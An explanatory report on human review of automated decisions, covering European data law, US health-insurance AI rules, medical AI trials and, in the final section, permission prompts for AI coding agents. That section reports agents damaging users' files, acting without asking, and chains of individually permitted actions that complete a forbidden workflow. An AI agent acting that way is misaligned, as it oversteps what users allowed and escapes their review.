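The words "similarly significant" refer to stakes, but European regulators' guidelines also give some weight to reversibility. An effect can qualify if it greatly changes someone's circumstances or choices, is prolonged or permanent, or leads to exclusion or discrimination. A temporary effect can therefore qualify too. Freezing the account that receives someone's wages would probably count even if the bank lifted the freeze within days, while freezing a forgotten account with forty pounds in it might not.

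#### Uber's automatic suspensions

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions much like the bank's. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the suspension became permanent. Suspended drivers lost their income from Uber, and the authority found that the company hadn't told drivers enough about the automation. The case covered 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers.

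Uber's fine was the second-largest penalty ever under European privacy law, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*. Uber has stopped the practices it was fined for and has appealed, so a court may still overturn the fine.

Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Letting drivers appeal later wouldn't meet that standard, because they would already have lost work. It also didn't help Uber that some suspensions were temporary. A bank that automatically freezes accounts over suspected fraud would face the same objection, though it might have a better defence if national law authorised automated fraud prevention, a purpose the GDPR's preamble mentions.

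#### When a score is already a decision

Companies could try to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them, with one firm's software calculating a score and another firm's employee acting on it. The EU's Court of Justice considered this arrangement in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the bureau gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision.

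The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, the bureau could explain the score but wouldn't have to, because it decided nothing, and the lender would have made the decision but couldn't explain the score. According to De Cooman's analysis of the judgment, the disputes include whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people have to invoke, and whether nominal human control is enough. The court treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects.

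The EU Court of Justice didn't fix a threshold for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost all applicants with a poor score. If a bank bought its fraud scores from a supplier and froze nearly every account above a certain score, the supplier might be making the decisions. That would be harder to argue if the bank's staff regularly released such accounts after phoning the customer.

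People also need to know enough about a decision to contest it. *France*, by the law firm Rödl, discusses a ruling of 27 February 2025 in which the same court balanced the right to this information against trade secrets. The case began when a phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court required an intelligible explanation of how the system had used the customer's data, and neither a formula alone nor a blanket claim of secrecy was enough. These rules can therefore apply to decisions about small sums too.

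### What counts as a person deciding?

If one click by an employee counted as human involvement, any organisation could easily avoid Article 22. The EU's data protection supervisor says it is a mistake to assume that no automated decision exists if a human supervises the system (EDPS, 2025). *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* describes the requirement as substantive participation. In a 2023 case about other Uber drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the company hadn't shown that its human involvement was much more than symbolic.

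How often people disagree with the machine can be a misleading test of human review. The bank's reviewer catches 120 wrongful freezes in 10,000 and mistakenly releases 49 others. That reviewer agrees with the software 98.3% of the time, compared with 100% for someone who approves everything. A regulator who looked only at agreement rates would have trouble telling the two apart, and the gap shrinks as the software improves.

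Regulators therefore examine the reviewer's job. The Spanish authority recommends assessing the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. European guidelines similarly expect the reviewer to be able to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. The bank's reviewer would lack authority if only a manager could release an account. A reviewer with full authority but no access to payroll records could hardly consider all the relevant data.

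In *Human review*, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office expects organisations to log when reviewers override the system and what they considered, which would help an outsider check the process. It also expects organisations to test the process on a sample of decisions, and warns that reviewers can introduce errors of their own. If the bank used mistaken releases to retrain its software, for example, the software could repeat the reviewer's errors.

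None of this requires the reviewer to improve the decisions. An organisation could comply with Article 22 even if review made its decisions worse, because the article also protects a person's interest in having someone consider their case.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a package that amends the GDPR and several other laws to cut the cost of compliance. The proposal would replace the right in Article 22 of the GDPR not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when organisations may make them. It would keep contract, law and consent as the three grounds for such decisions.

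The Commission's second proposed change matters more than the first, because the SCHUFA ruling already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions. The second change would let organisations rely on the "necessary for a contract" exception even if a person could have made the decision. Regulators have read that exception narrowly, so an organisation that could reach its goal by less intrusive means, such as having a person decide, may not be able to use it now. Under the change, a lender could automate refusals even if it had enough staff to read every application, as long as the decision itself was necessary for the contract. Applicants could still demand human intervention afterwards.

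The change would give businesses a clearer rule, and it could improve decisions where people make more mistakes than software. But it would make human review optional for many decisions that now require a person's involvement, regardless of whether errors are easy to notice or undo.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, also have to agree. The Council announced its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It would keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026) expects Parliament to settle its own in February 2027. Negotiations between the three institutions can start only after that, and Article 22 applies as it stands until a new law takes effect.

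### Decisions that leave officials a choice

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Discretion means a choice between lawful outcomes, such as whether to waive a repayment that would cause hardship. A margin of judgement exists where courts largely defer to an official's assessment, as they do with an examiner's view of an essay.

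The idea is that a legislature gives officials a choice so that they can weigh each person's circumstances. A machine that applied the same rule to everyone would defeat that purpose, however accurate it was. Huq has a similar worry about automating decisions with an ethical component, but authorities can apply the legal category in section 35a without settling what counts as ethical.

This test doesn't depend on the stakes or on whether the decision can be reversed. If a statute fixes a pension by formula, a machine may be able to decide the amount, even though the pensioner lives on the money. But an official has to decide whether to waive a €20 fee if the law leaves that choice to the town, even if the town could correct the decision the next morning.

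The exclusion is narrower than it may look, because it doesn't cover many decisions that require interpretation. When a statute uses a vague word such as "reliable", German courts usually assume that the word has one correct meaning and check the official's reading in full, so the official has no margin of judgement. If another law had authorised the automation, a rule like section 35a therefore might not have stopped Michigan's software from accusing people of fraud. The Michigan findings were often wrong about the facts, which can happen even when the law leaves no choice about the decision.

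Section 24 of the same act partly covers this by requiring an authority that automates decisions to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automatic procedure would miss. An online form might have a box for unusual circumstances, and any entry there would send the case to an official. This works like selective review triggered by the applicant, so it helps those who know which of their circumstances are unusual. Tax assessments follow separate rules in the Fiscal Code, including the filter and random checks described above.

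French data protection law prohibits court decisions based on automated processing, according to CNIL (2024), the country's data protection authority. For other decisions that significantly affect someone's life, the law requires human intervention, except for certain administrative decisions. Even then, an authority may not decide an administrative appeal by automated processing alone, so a person who receives an automated refusal can get a human decision, but only by appealing.

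### Permission with safeguards in Britain and California

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have generally been allowed to automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards. They must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The government can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

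The old restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. An organisation that uses such data for a significant decision must get explicit consent or meet strict legal conditions before it can automate the decision. The strictest rule therefore depends on the kind of data used. A lender could automatically refuse a mortgage using only income and payment history, but an insurer might not be able to automate a much smaller, though still significant, decision that used a medical record. Sensitive data may increase the risk of discrimination, but it is a poor guide to how much money someone could lose or whether they could get it back.

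For the bank, the British approach resembles giving customers prompt notice and a quick way to lift a freeze, which was cheaper than a review gate in the earlier calculation. That result depended on nearly all wrongly affected customers getting the error reversed in time. The law requires notice and a right to challenge, but it can't make customers act on them, so its safeguards suit errors that people notice and can get corrected quickly.

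Germany and the UK differ most over decisions by public bodies. A British council could in principle let software decide on a discretionary hardship payment, subject to the safeguards and to general rules against officials giving away their discretion. Section 35a would prevent a German authority from doing this, even if it offered an immediate human review.

California's rules on automated decision-making technology cover many large businesses that use it for significant decisions, including those about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. These businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. To fall outside them, a business needs a person who can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

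A business that does use the technology must give notice beforehand and generally has to let people opt out. It can refuse an opt-out in some cases, including where it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Opting out of automated tenant screening prevents a wrong automated refusal, but an appeal may succeed only after the flat has gone to another tenant. The exception applies even if a successful appeal can't restore what the person lost.

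### Human oversight of listed uses

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including hiring, grading exams, scoring credit and deciding on public benefits. Article 14 requires the makers of systems for these uses to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For most of these uses, the article doesn't require a person to approve each output.

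Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) recommend something close to this in *Humans in the Loop*. They object to "carelessly placing a human in the loop" and want lawmakers to regulate the person and the machine as one system. They also point out that a person in such a system can have many roles, and that lawmakers have to choose among them. For instance, someone meant to correct errors needs time and evidence, while someone meant to answer for the decision needs control over how the organisation uses the software.

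Article 14 of the EU AI Act clearly requires human review in only one case: remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if applying it would be disproportionate, so the check can be removed in areas where a false match could do great harm.

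If the bank required two independent reviewers, each as accurate as its single reviewer, to approve a freeze before it took effect, its figures imply that they would miss 16% of wrongful freezes instead of 40%, because both would have to overlook the same one. But either could mistakenly block a justified freeze, so the rate of wrong overrides would almost double.

| Out of 10,000 freezes | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
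|---|---|---|
| Wrongful freezes that take effect | 80 | 32 |
| Accounts wrongly released to thieves | 49 | About 98 |
| Total errors | 129 | About 130 |
| Cost of review | $40,000 | $80,000 |

The bank would pay twice as much for about the same number of errors, which is worthwhile only if a wrongful freeze is much worse than a wrong release. A second check is easier to justify for biometric identification, because a false match could lead police to arrest an innocent person, while a missed match may leave police where they were before the search. The second check will help less than these figures suggest if both people look at the same blurred photograph and make the same mistake.

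Article 14 was due to apply to most listed uses from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed it to 2 December 2027. They postponed it to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Organisations that use AI for hiring or credit scoring must still comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

When the Commission considers adding a use to the AI Act's list, it must take into account how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome, and it may not treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. Once a use is on the list, though, Article 14 doesn't distinguish between a decision that lasts a day and one that lasts for life. The list covers credit scoring but excludes software for detecting financial fraud, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to the bank's freezing software even if its mistakes left people without wages.

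The US government applies a comparable test to its own agencies. Under a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, train their operators, and provide human oversight suited to the purpose. Where appropriate, people affected by a decision must be able to get a human review and appeal.

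The memorandum leaves each agency to decide what oversight is suitable, so it doesn't generally require a person to review AI outputs before they take effect. An agency can require human review before an irreversible decision and rely on appeals for one it can easily correct, but it can also rely on appeals for both to save money. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if following it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer has to track these waivers and report them to the budget office.

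## Which medical and health insurance decisions need a clinician's review?

American health insurance rules are often more specific than general laws on automated decisions, which usually leave organisations some choice about when to involve a person. When prior authorisation depends on whether a treatment is medically necessary, a common state rule lets software approve the request but requires a clinician to make, or at least review, a refusal.

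### Software may approve, but a clinician must refuse

*States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) compares laws that six states passed in 2026. KFF discusses California, Illinois and Texas. With those three and Arizona, at least ten states restrict how insurers use AI or automated systems in these decisions, though not all ten require a clinician's review. At least 25 states have also issued guidance on how their existing insurance laws apply to AI.

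The wording varies a good deal. The table includes Washington State's new law, *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), which passed both houses with no votes against it.

| State | Limit on software | What the clinician must do | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 1120) | May not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | Decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | January 2025 |
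| Texas (SB 815) | May not make a refusal, "wholly or partly" | Make the refusal | September 2025 |
| Washington (SB 5395) | May not be the "sole means" of denying, delaying or modifying care | Evaluate the clinical issues, using the same kinds of information as in California | June 2026 |
| Arizona (HB 2175) | May not be the only thing the insurer's medical director relies on | Review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgement | July 2026 |
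| Georgia (SB 544) | May take part in decisions, but may not refuse alone | Review and approve the refusal | January 2027 |
| Utah (SB 319) | May not dictate a refusal | Form an independent medical judgement, separate from the AI's recommendation | January 2027 |

Suppose software recommends refusing a back operation, and a doctor signs off because the recommendation seems plausible. If the law only bars AI from being the sole basis for a refusal, the insurer can argue that the doctor's agreement was a second basis. A law requiring independent judgement would make the doctor work out from the patient's records whether the operation is necessary. Washington's law uses the weaker phrase, "sole means", but also specifies what the clinician should consider, so a signature alone shouldn't be enough there. Insurers in Georgia may find such a refusal easier to defend, because a clinician who approves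 the software's decision has met the legal requirement.

Texas has the strictest wording, but even there it's unclear what counts as "partly" making a refusal. An insurer might let software approve 92 of every 100 requests and send the other eight to a doctor. The software has refused nothing, yet the doctor knows that every request in the queue failed the software's test. The insurer could hide that signal by mixing in some requests that the software would have approved, but the laws in the table don't require this.

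An insurer can also avoid a formal refusal by stalling or by approving something cheaper. Washington State limits both tactics. Insurers there must decide an ordinary electronic request within three days, and an urgent one within one day, of having the necessary information. If they approve a less intensive service than the doctor requested, the patient can appeal as if they had refused the request. A refusal notice must also give the credentials and specialty of the clinician who oversaw the decision, so a patient can object if, for example, an eye doctor oversaw the refusal of a back operation.

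Some states collect evidence that could reveal careless review. Washington's insurers must report how many requests they denied with AI's help. Maryland requires quarterly figures on refusals, including whether AI was used, and its insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase. In Indiana, an insurer may not use AI alone to pay a claim at a lower rate unless a health professional has reviewed the patient's record. A provider there may not submit a claim written by AI until the provider or a billing professional has reviewed it.

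### Patients whom the state laws don't reach

Most American workers with job-based health insurance are in self-insured plans, where the employer pays the medical bills and often hires an insurer only to run the plan. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on workplace benefits, generally exempts private employers' self-insured plans from state insurance law. KFF expects ERISA to also override state rules on AI in claims review. Two people in Seattle could therefore have cards from the same insurer, but only one would have a right under Washington law to a clinician's decision.

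ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the government hasn't explained what that means when an insurer uses AI. The Labor Department sued one large claims administrator for allegedly denying claims in bulk without judging medical necessity case by case. The company settled and set up a fund for patients. In 2025, many insurers pledged to have medical professionals review denials made on clinical grounds. The pledge may help people whom state law doesn't cover, but it is voluntary.

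People on public insurance depend mainly on federal rules. Medicare Advantage plans must have a health professional review refusals, and they may not judge medical necessity with software that doesn't account for the patient's individual circumstances. In Medicaid managed care plans, which cover people on low incomes, "an individual" with suitable expertise must make any decision to deny a service. Washington State's legislature said it wanted to extend its new protections to these plans as soon as feasible.

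In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. His administration later asked Congress to replace "cumbersome" state AI laws with a national standard, while leaving states free to enforce general laws that protect consumers and prevent fraud. A rule about who may refuse medical care could fall into either group. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the outcome depends on Congress and the courts. Arizona's requirement may be easier to defend than most because it bans relying solely on a recommendation from any other source, whether a machine or a colleague.

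### Why single out refusals?

Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington's law, argued that only physicians should be able to deny care, because "they've taken an oath to do no harm" (Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026)). That reasoning would also justify having physicians decide approvals, since unnecessary surgery can do harm too.

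A better reason to review only refusals is that a doctor has already examined the patient and recommended the treatment in every approved case. Software that refuses a request overrules the doctor who recommended the treatment. An insurer loses money when it wrongly approves something expensive, so it will check those cases even if no law requires it, but it may save money when it wrongly refuses. Reviewing only refusals is also much cheaper, because Medicare Advantage insurers refuse only about one request in 13.

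Still, whether a decision is a refusal or an approval is only a rough guide to what a mistake would cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinical review costs $40 and catches 60% of errors. If 10% of refusals are wrong and each wrong refusal costs the patient $3,000, each review prevents $180 of harm. If 5% of approved scans are unnecessary and each wastes $600, reviewing an approval prevents only $18 of waste, less than the review costs. Reviewing only refusals works well in this case. But if 5% of approved back operations are unnecessary and each costs $30,000, reviewing an approval prevents $900 of loss, five times as much as reviewing a refusal. Unnecessary surgery is also irreversible, while a patient can appeal a refusal.

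That calculation leaves out the reviewer's mistakes. If the reviewer also blocks 5% of the justified operations, costing each patient $20,000, the damage comes to $950 per review, which cancels the benefit. Such mistakes are likely because the reviewer has only the file, while the surgeon has seen the patient. On the other hand, the surgeon gets paid for operating. A second clinician's opinion on some approvals may therefore be worthwhile, particularly if that clinician examines the patient and gains nothing from either answer.

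The federal government is testing AI-assisted checks for wasteful care in traditional Medicare through WISeR, a six-state programme. Only clinicians can refuse coverage, but the companies running the checks earn a share of the spending they avert. Requiring human review doesn't remove the incentive to refuse coverage, because the same companies employ the reviewers.

### Refusals in 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system called PxDx at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers. The system checked whether the test or procedure on a claim was on Cigna's list of those acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the claim went to a Cigna doctor, who could sign refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

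Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that didn't use AI, that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that most claims it handled were paid automatically. It also pointed out that the review happened after treatment, so nobody was denied care. That makes the stakes lower than in a dispute over a planned operation, but a patient could still be left with the bill.

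The newer laws would treat the Cigna doctors' work differently. A signature after 1.2 seconds might satisfy a rule that software can't be the sole basis for a refusal, but it couldn't satisfy a duty to consider the patient's history. Washington's duty applies only to requests made before treatment, so it wouldn't cover bills like these, but Arizona's also covers claims. Neither state could do much for patients in self-insured plans. And if PxDx was only a code-matching tool, a law limited to AI might not cover it, even though unread refusals are no better when simple software produces them.

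### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The dispute over UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, is about how free the human reviewers were to disagree with a prediction tool. Its subsidiary naviHealth used the tool, called nH Predict, to estimate how long a patient would need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with earlier patients in a database. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued in federal court in Minnesota. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home therapy after 19 days, and his family spent about $150,000 on his care over the following year.

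The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used the predictions in place of doctors' judgement and that the tool had a 90% error rate. That figure is the alleged share of appealed refusals that were overturned, so it isn't the error rate for all the tool's predictions. UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions. It said the tool helps staff and families plan a patient's care, and that medical directors decide coverage using Medicare's criteria.

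The news site STAT reported that naviHealth had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted, which is less than five hours on a 20-day stay. If the report is right, having a person make the decision would have done little to protect patients, because employees risked trouble at work for using their own judgement.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families pursue two claims for breach of contract. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians made coverage decisions, so the court can consider whether the company kept that promise without deciding what Medicare should have covered. The case moved to the exchange of evidence, and no court has yet ruled on whether the tool replaced the doctors. KFF reported in May 2026 that class actions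 over insurers' algorithms were still in court.

### Mammograms with one reader instead of two

Insurers' doctors decide whether a plan will pay for care. When AI helps with the care itself, there may be no refusal to trigger a review. If the AI misses a cancer, for example, the patient receives a reassuring result. Hospitals therefore have to choose which results a clinician reads.

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in European breast screening. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one supported by AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. In the interim results, the AI-supported group had 44% fewer readings, or a little over one per woman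 instead of two.

Gommers and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were no more common with AI. The rest were interval cancers, which are found between screenings. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

Per 1,000 women, the AI group had about 6.4 cancers found at screening and 1.55 found later (interval cancers), compared with 5.0 and 1.76 in the other group. The AI group therefore had about 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have been caught in time at the next screening, or might never have caused trouble. Longer follow-up could show how many women benefited from having them found.

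The trial is good evidence that hospitals can stop using a second reader for most mammograms. The radiologists did at least as well with AI support, even though wrong AI suggestions misled readers in other experiments. But a radiologist still looked at every image, so the trial can't show what would happen if nobody did.

### Devices that work without a clinician

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed software to screen people for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness, without an eye specialist reading the images. It authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, in 2018. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software checks the images for disease that is more than mild. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and the others return for screening in 12 months.

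The maker tested the device on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The trial's minimum targets were to detect 85% of people with the disease and correctly clear 82.5% of people without it. Experts at a separate reading centre used more detailed images to determine who had the disease. Among the 819 patients whose results the researchers could compare, the software detected 173 of 198 cases (87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 people without the disease (89.5%).

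If 1,000 people with diabetes use a device this accurate and 100 of them have the eye disease, it will refer about 87 of those 100 to a specialist, along with about 94 people who don't have it. The specialist will identify the false alarms, but no specialist will review the negative results given to the other 13 or so patients with the disease. This is the opposite of the insurance rule, because a person checks the positive findings while the software alone decides who needs nothing more. The arrangement is tolerable because the disease usually develops slowly, so the next screening may catch it, and because many people with diabetes don't get their eyes checked at all. It would be a poor arrangement for a disease that can kill within weeks.

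The Lithuanian company Oxipit received European approval in 2022 for ChestLink, which writes the final report on a chest X-ray if it classifies the image as normal with high confidence. A radiologist reads every other X-ray, including all those in which ChestLink detects an abnormality and most of the normal ones.

Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink on old X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, including 616 of the 617 with critical findings. It would have reported on only 120 of the 429 normal ones, saving radiologists about 8% of their reading. The radiologists' original reports had identified only 72% of the abnormal images, but this comparison favors the software because it could refer uncertain X-rays to a radiologist, as it did with nearly three-quarters of the normal ones.

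ChestLink would have issued 130 "normal" reports without a radiologist, and 10 of them, about one in 13, would have been wrong because the X-ray was abnormal. Only one of those ten patients had a critical finding. The error rate was this high partly because most of these hospital patients had abnormal X-rays. Among healthy people having a routine check, a much smaller share of its reports would be wrong.

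European approval didn't require a public trial with fixed targets like the American one. An accredited body paid by the manufacturer examines the technical file and the clinical evidence. EU law doesn't require makers of software in ChestLink's risk class to publish a summary of that evidence. A hospital that wants to know how many patients the software would wrongly clear should therefore test it on its own past X-rays first.

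### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Eye screening and X-ray software are each used to answer a narrow question about an image. In January 2026, Utah began a trial of software that may eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor. The company, Doctronic, needed Utah to suspend some of the state's licensing rules. The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides had signed even though the title calls it a draft.

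A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refer the case to a physician, which it must do if the case is complex, contains conflicting information or falls outside the guidelines. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who knows that the renewal came from an AI.

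The software may not start a new medicine or change a treatment. It may renew only the 192 medicines on an agreed list, which excludes controlled substances such as opioids. The company also left out injectable drugs as a precaution, but the list still ranges from vitamin E to flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats and can itself cause dangerous ones. It also includes apixaban, a blood thinner. Wrongly renewing apixaban can lead to bleeding, and wrongly withholding it can lead to a stroke, so neither choice is a safe default, whereas approval roughly is in insurance.

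The agreement relaxes human review in three phases. In October, ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) described a similar plan for a second company, Nolla Health, whose software prescribes acne creams.

| Human review | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each one before it takes effect | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
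| A physician reviews them afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, every decision | Next 500 patients, daily |
| A physician reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | Weekly |

Doctronic's Utah trial was still in its first phase seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A doctor had to approve every renewal in that phase, so the trial had not yet tested the software acting alone. Fierce Healthcare described the second phase as a check on 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires a physician to check every decision in that phase. The state can change the plan in writing.

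#### What the doctors found

During the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, they wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. When the software declined to renew, physicians thought the decision was right 69% of the time and too cautious 31%.

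If those shares held for 1,000 requests, the software would recommend 720 renewals, and neither physician would agree with about 22 of them. It would also needlessly pass about 87 patients to a doctor. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more. That would spare some of those patients a wait, but it could increase unsafe renewals, and the results from the first 250 patients would be from an earlier version of the system.

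The method behind the 97% figure favored the software. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the software, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Both physicians relied on information the software had gathered, so neither would have known about a fainting spell if it had failed to ask. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

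The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone can't show that the tool is safe to use independently, and added that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Doctronic counters that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed the benefit of giving the software access to patients' full health records against how little information clinicians often have when they renew a prescription. Comparing the software with clinicians is fair, but if clinicians renew prescriptions carelessly, matching them is a low standard.

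About three months into the trial, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Cases where doctors and the software disagreed carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, and the office had no solid evidence yet that patients were benefiting.

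Even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase has a serious error, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. If the next 1,000 patients also have none, that limit falls to about 0.24%. Those limits apply to the mix of medicines that people request. If nearly all of them want blood pressure pills, the doctors will learn very little about flecainide. Utah could require doctors to review a set number of cases for each riskier group of drugs before letting the software renew that group alone.

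#### Who may relax the requirement?

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the trial only after it had begun. In April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The state refused because a licensed physician was reviewing every refill (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That is a good answer for the first phase, but the board was mainly worried about what would come after it. The two sides have since formed a joint working group, and the department has invited the board to examine the trial data.

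Nolla's trial goes further, because no doctor has prescribed the medicine before. But the stakes are lower, because its software offers only treatments applied to the skin, doesn't treat severe acne, and chooses from treatment plans approved in advance. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. However, the first phase is small. Even if there were no serious errors among its hundred patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be almost 3%.

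Utah can waive only its own rules, not federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's software may count as a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, and that federal law may reserve prescribing for licensed humans. Doctronic's status is also uncertain, and its executives wouldn't tell a reporter for ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) whether they had sought the FDA's permission. If the FDA decided that either product was a device that needed its approval, the company might have to run the kind of trial that the makers of eye-screening software ran, whatever Utah's doctors had found in their first few hundred cases.

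## When should an AI agent have to ask before it acts?

In the first phase of Utah's trial, a doctor approves one prescription renewal at a time. An AI agent, a system that uses tools to do things like run code or send messages, can take hundreds of actions to finish one task. If a person has to approve every action, a single task can require hundreds of reviews.

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, such as Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Suppose a programmer asks one of them to fix the checkout page of an online shop. The agent searches the code, edits a file, installs a missing package, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. Under strict settings, a permission prompt appears before each command or edit and the agent waits for the programmer's approval, so each prompt is a review gate on a single action.

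*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent acted without asking, often because the user preferred that risk to answering hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a command to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

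### Asking only about irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool, by agents that customers had built on the company's Claude models. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

That is one action in 125. In a task with 500 actions, asking only about the irreversible ones would produce 4 prompts instead of 500. At ten seconds each, the user would spend 40 seconds answering prompts instead of 83 minutes.

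These figures are uncertain because Claude did the labelling and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting customers' data. In the checks they could make, Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit. Small classification errors also matter because irreversible actions are so rare. If software wrongly labelled 1% of the reversible actions as irreversible, the 500-action task would produce about nine prompts instead of four. Missing an irreversible action would be worse, because the action would take effect without human review.

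Anthropic could examine only single calls, not the longer sequences they belonged to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a shared folder, and an hour later makes the folder public so that a colleague can open it. Each step looks reversible, because someone can delete the copy or change the setting back, but strangers may already have downloaded the list.

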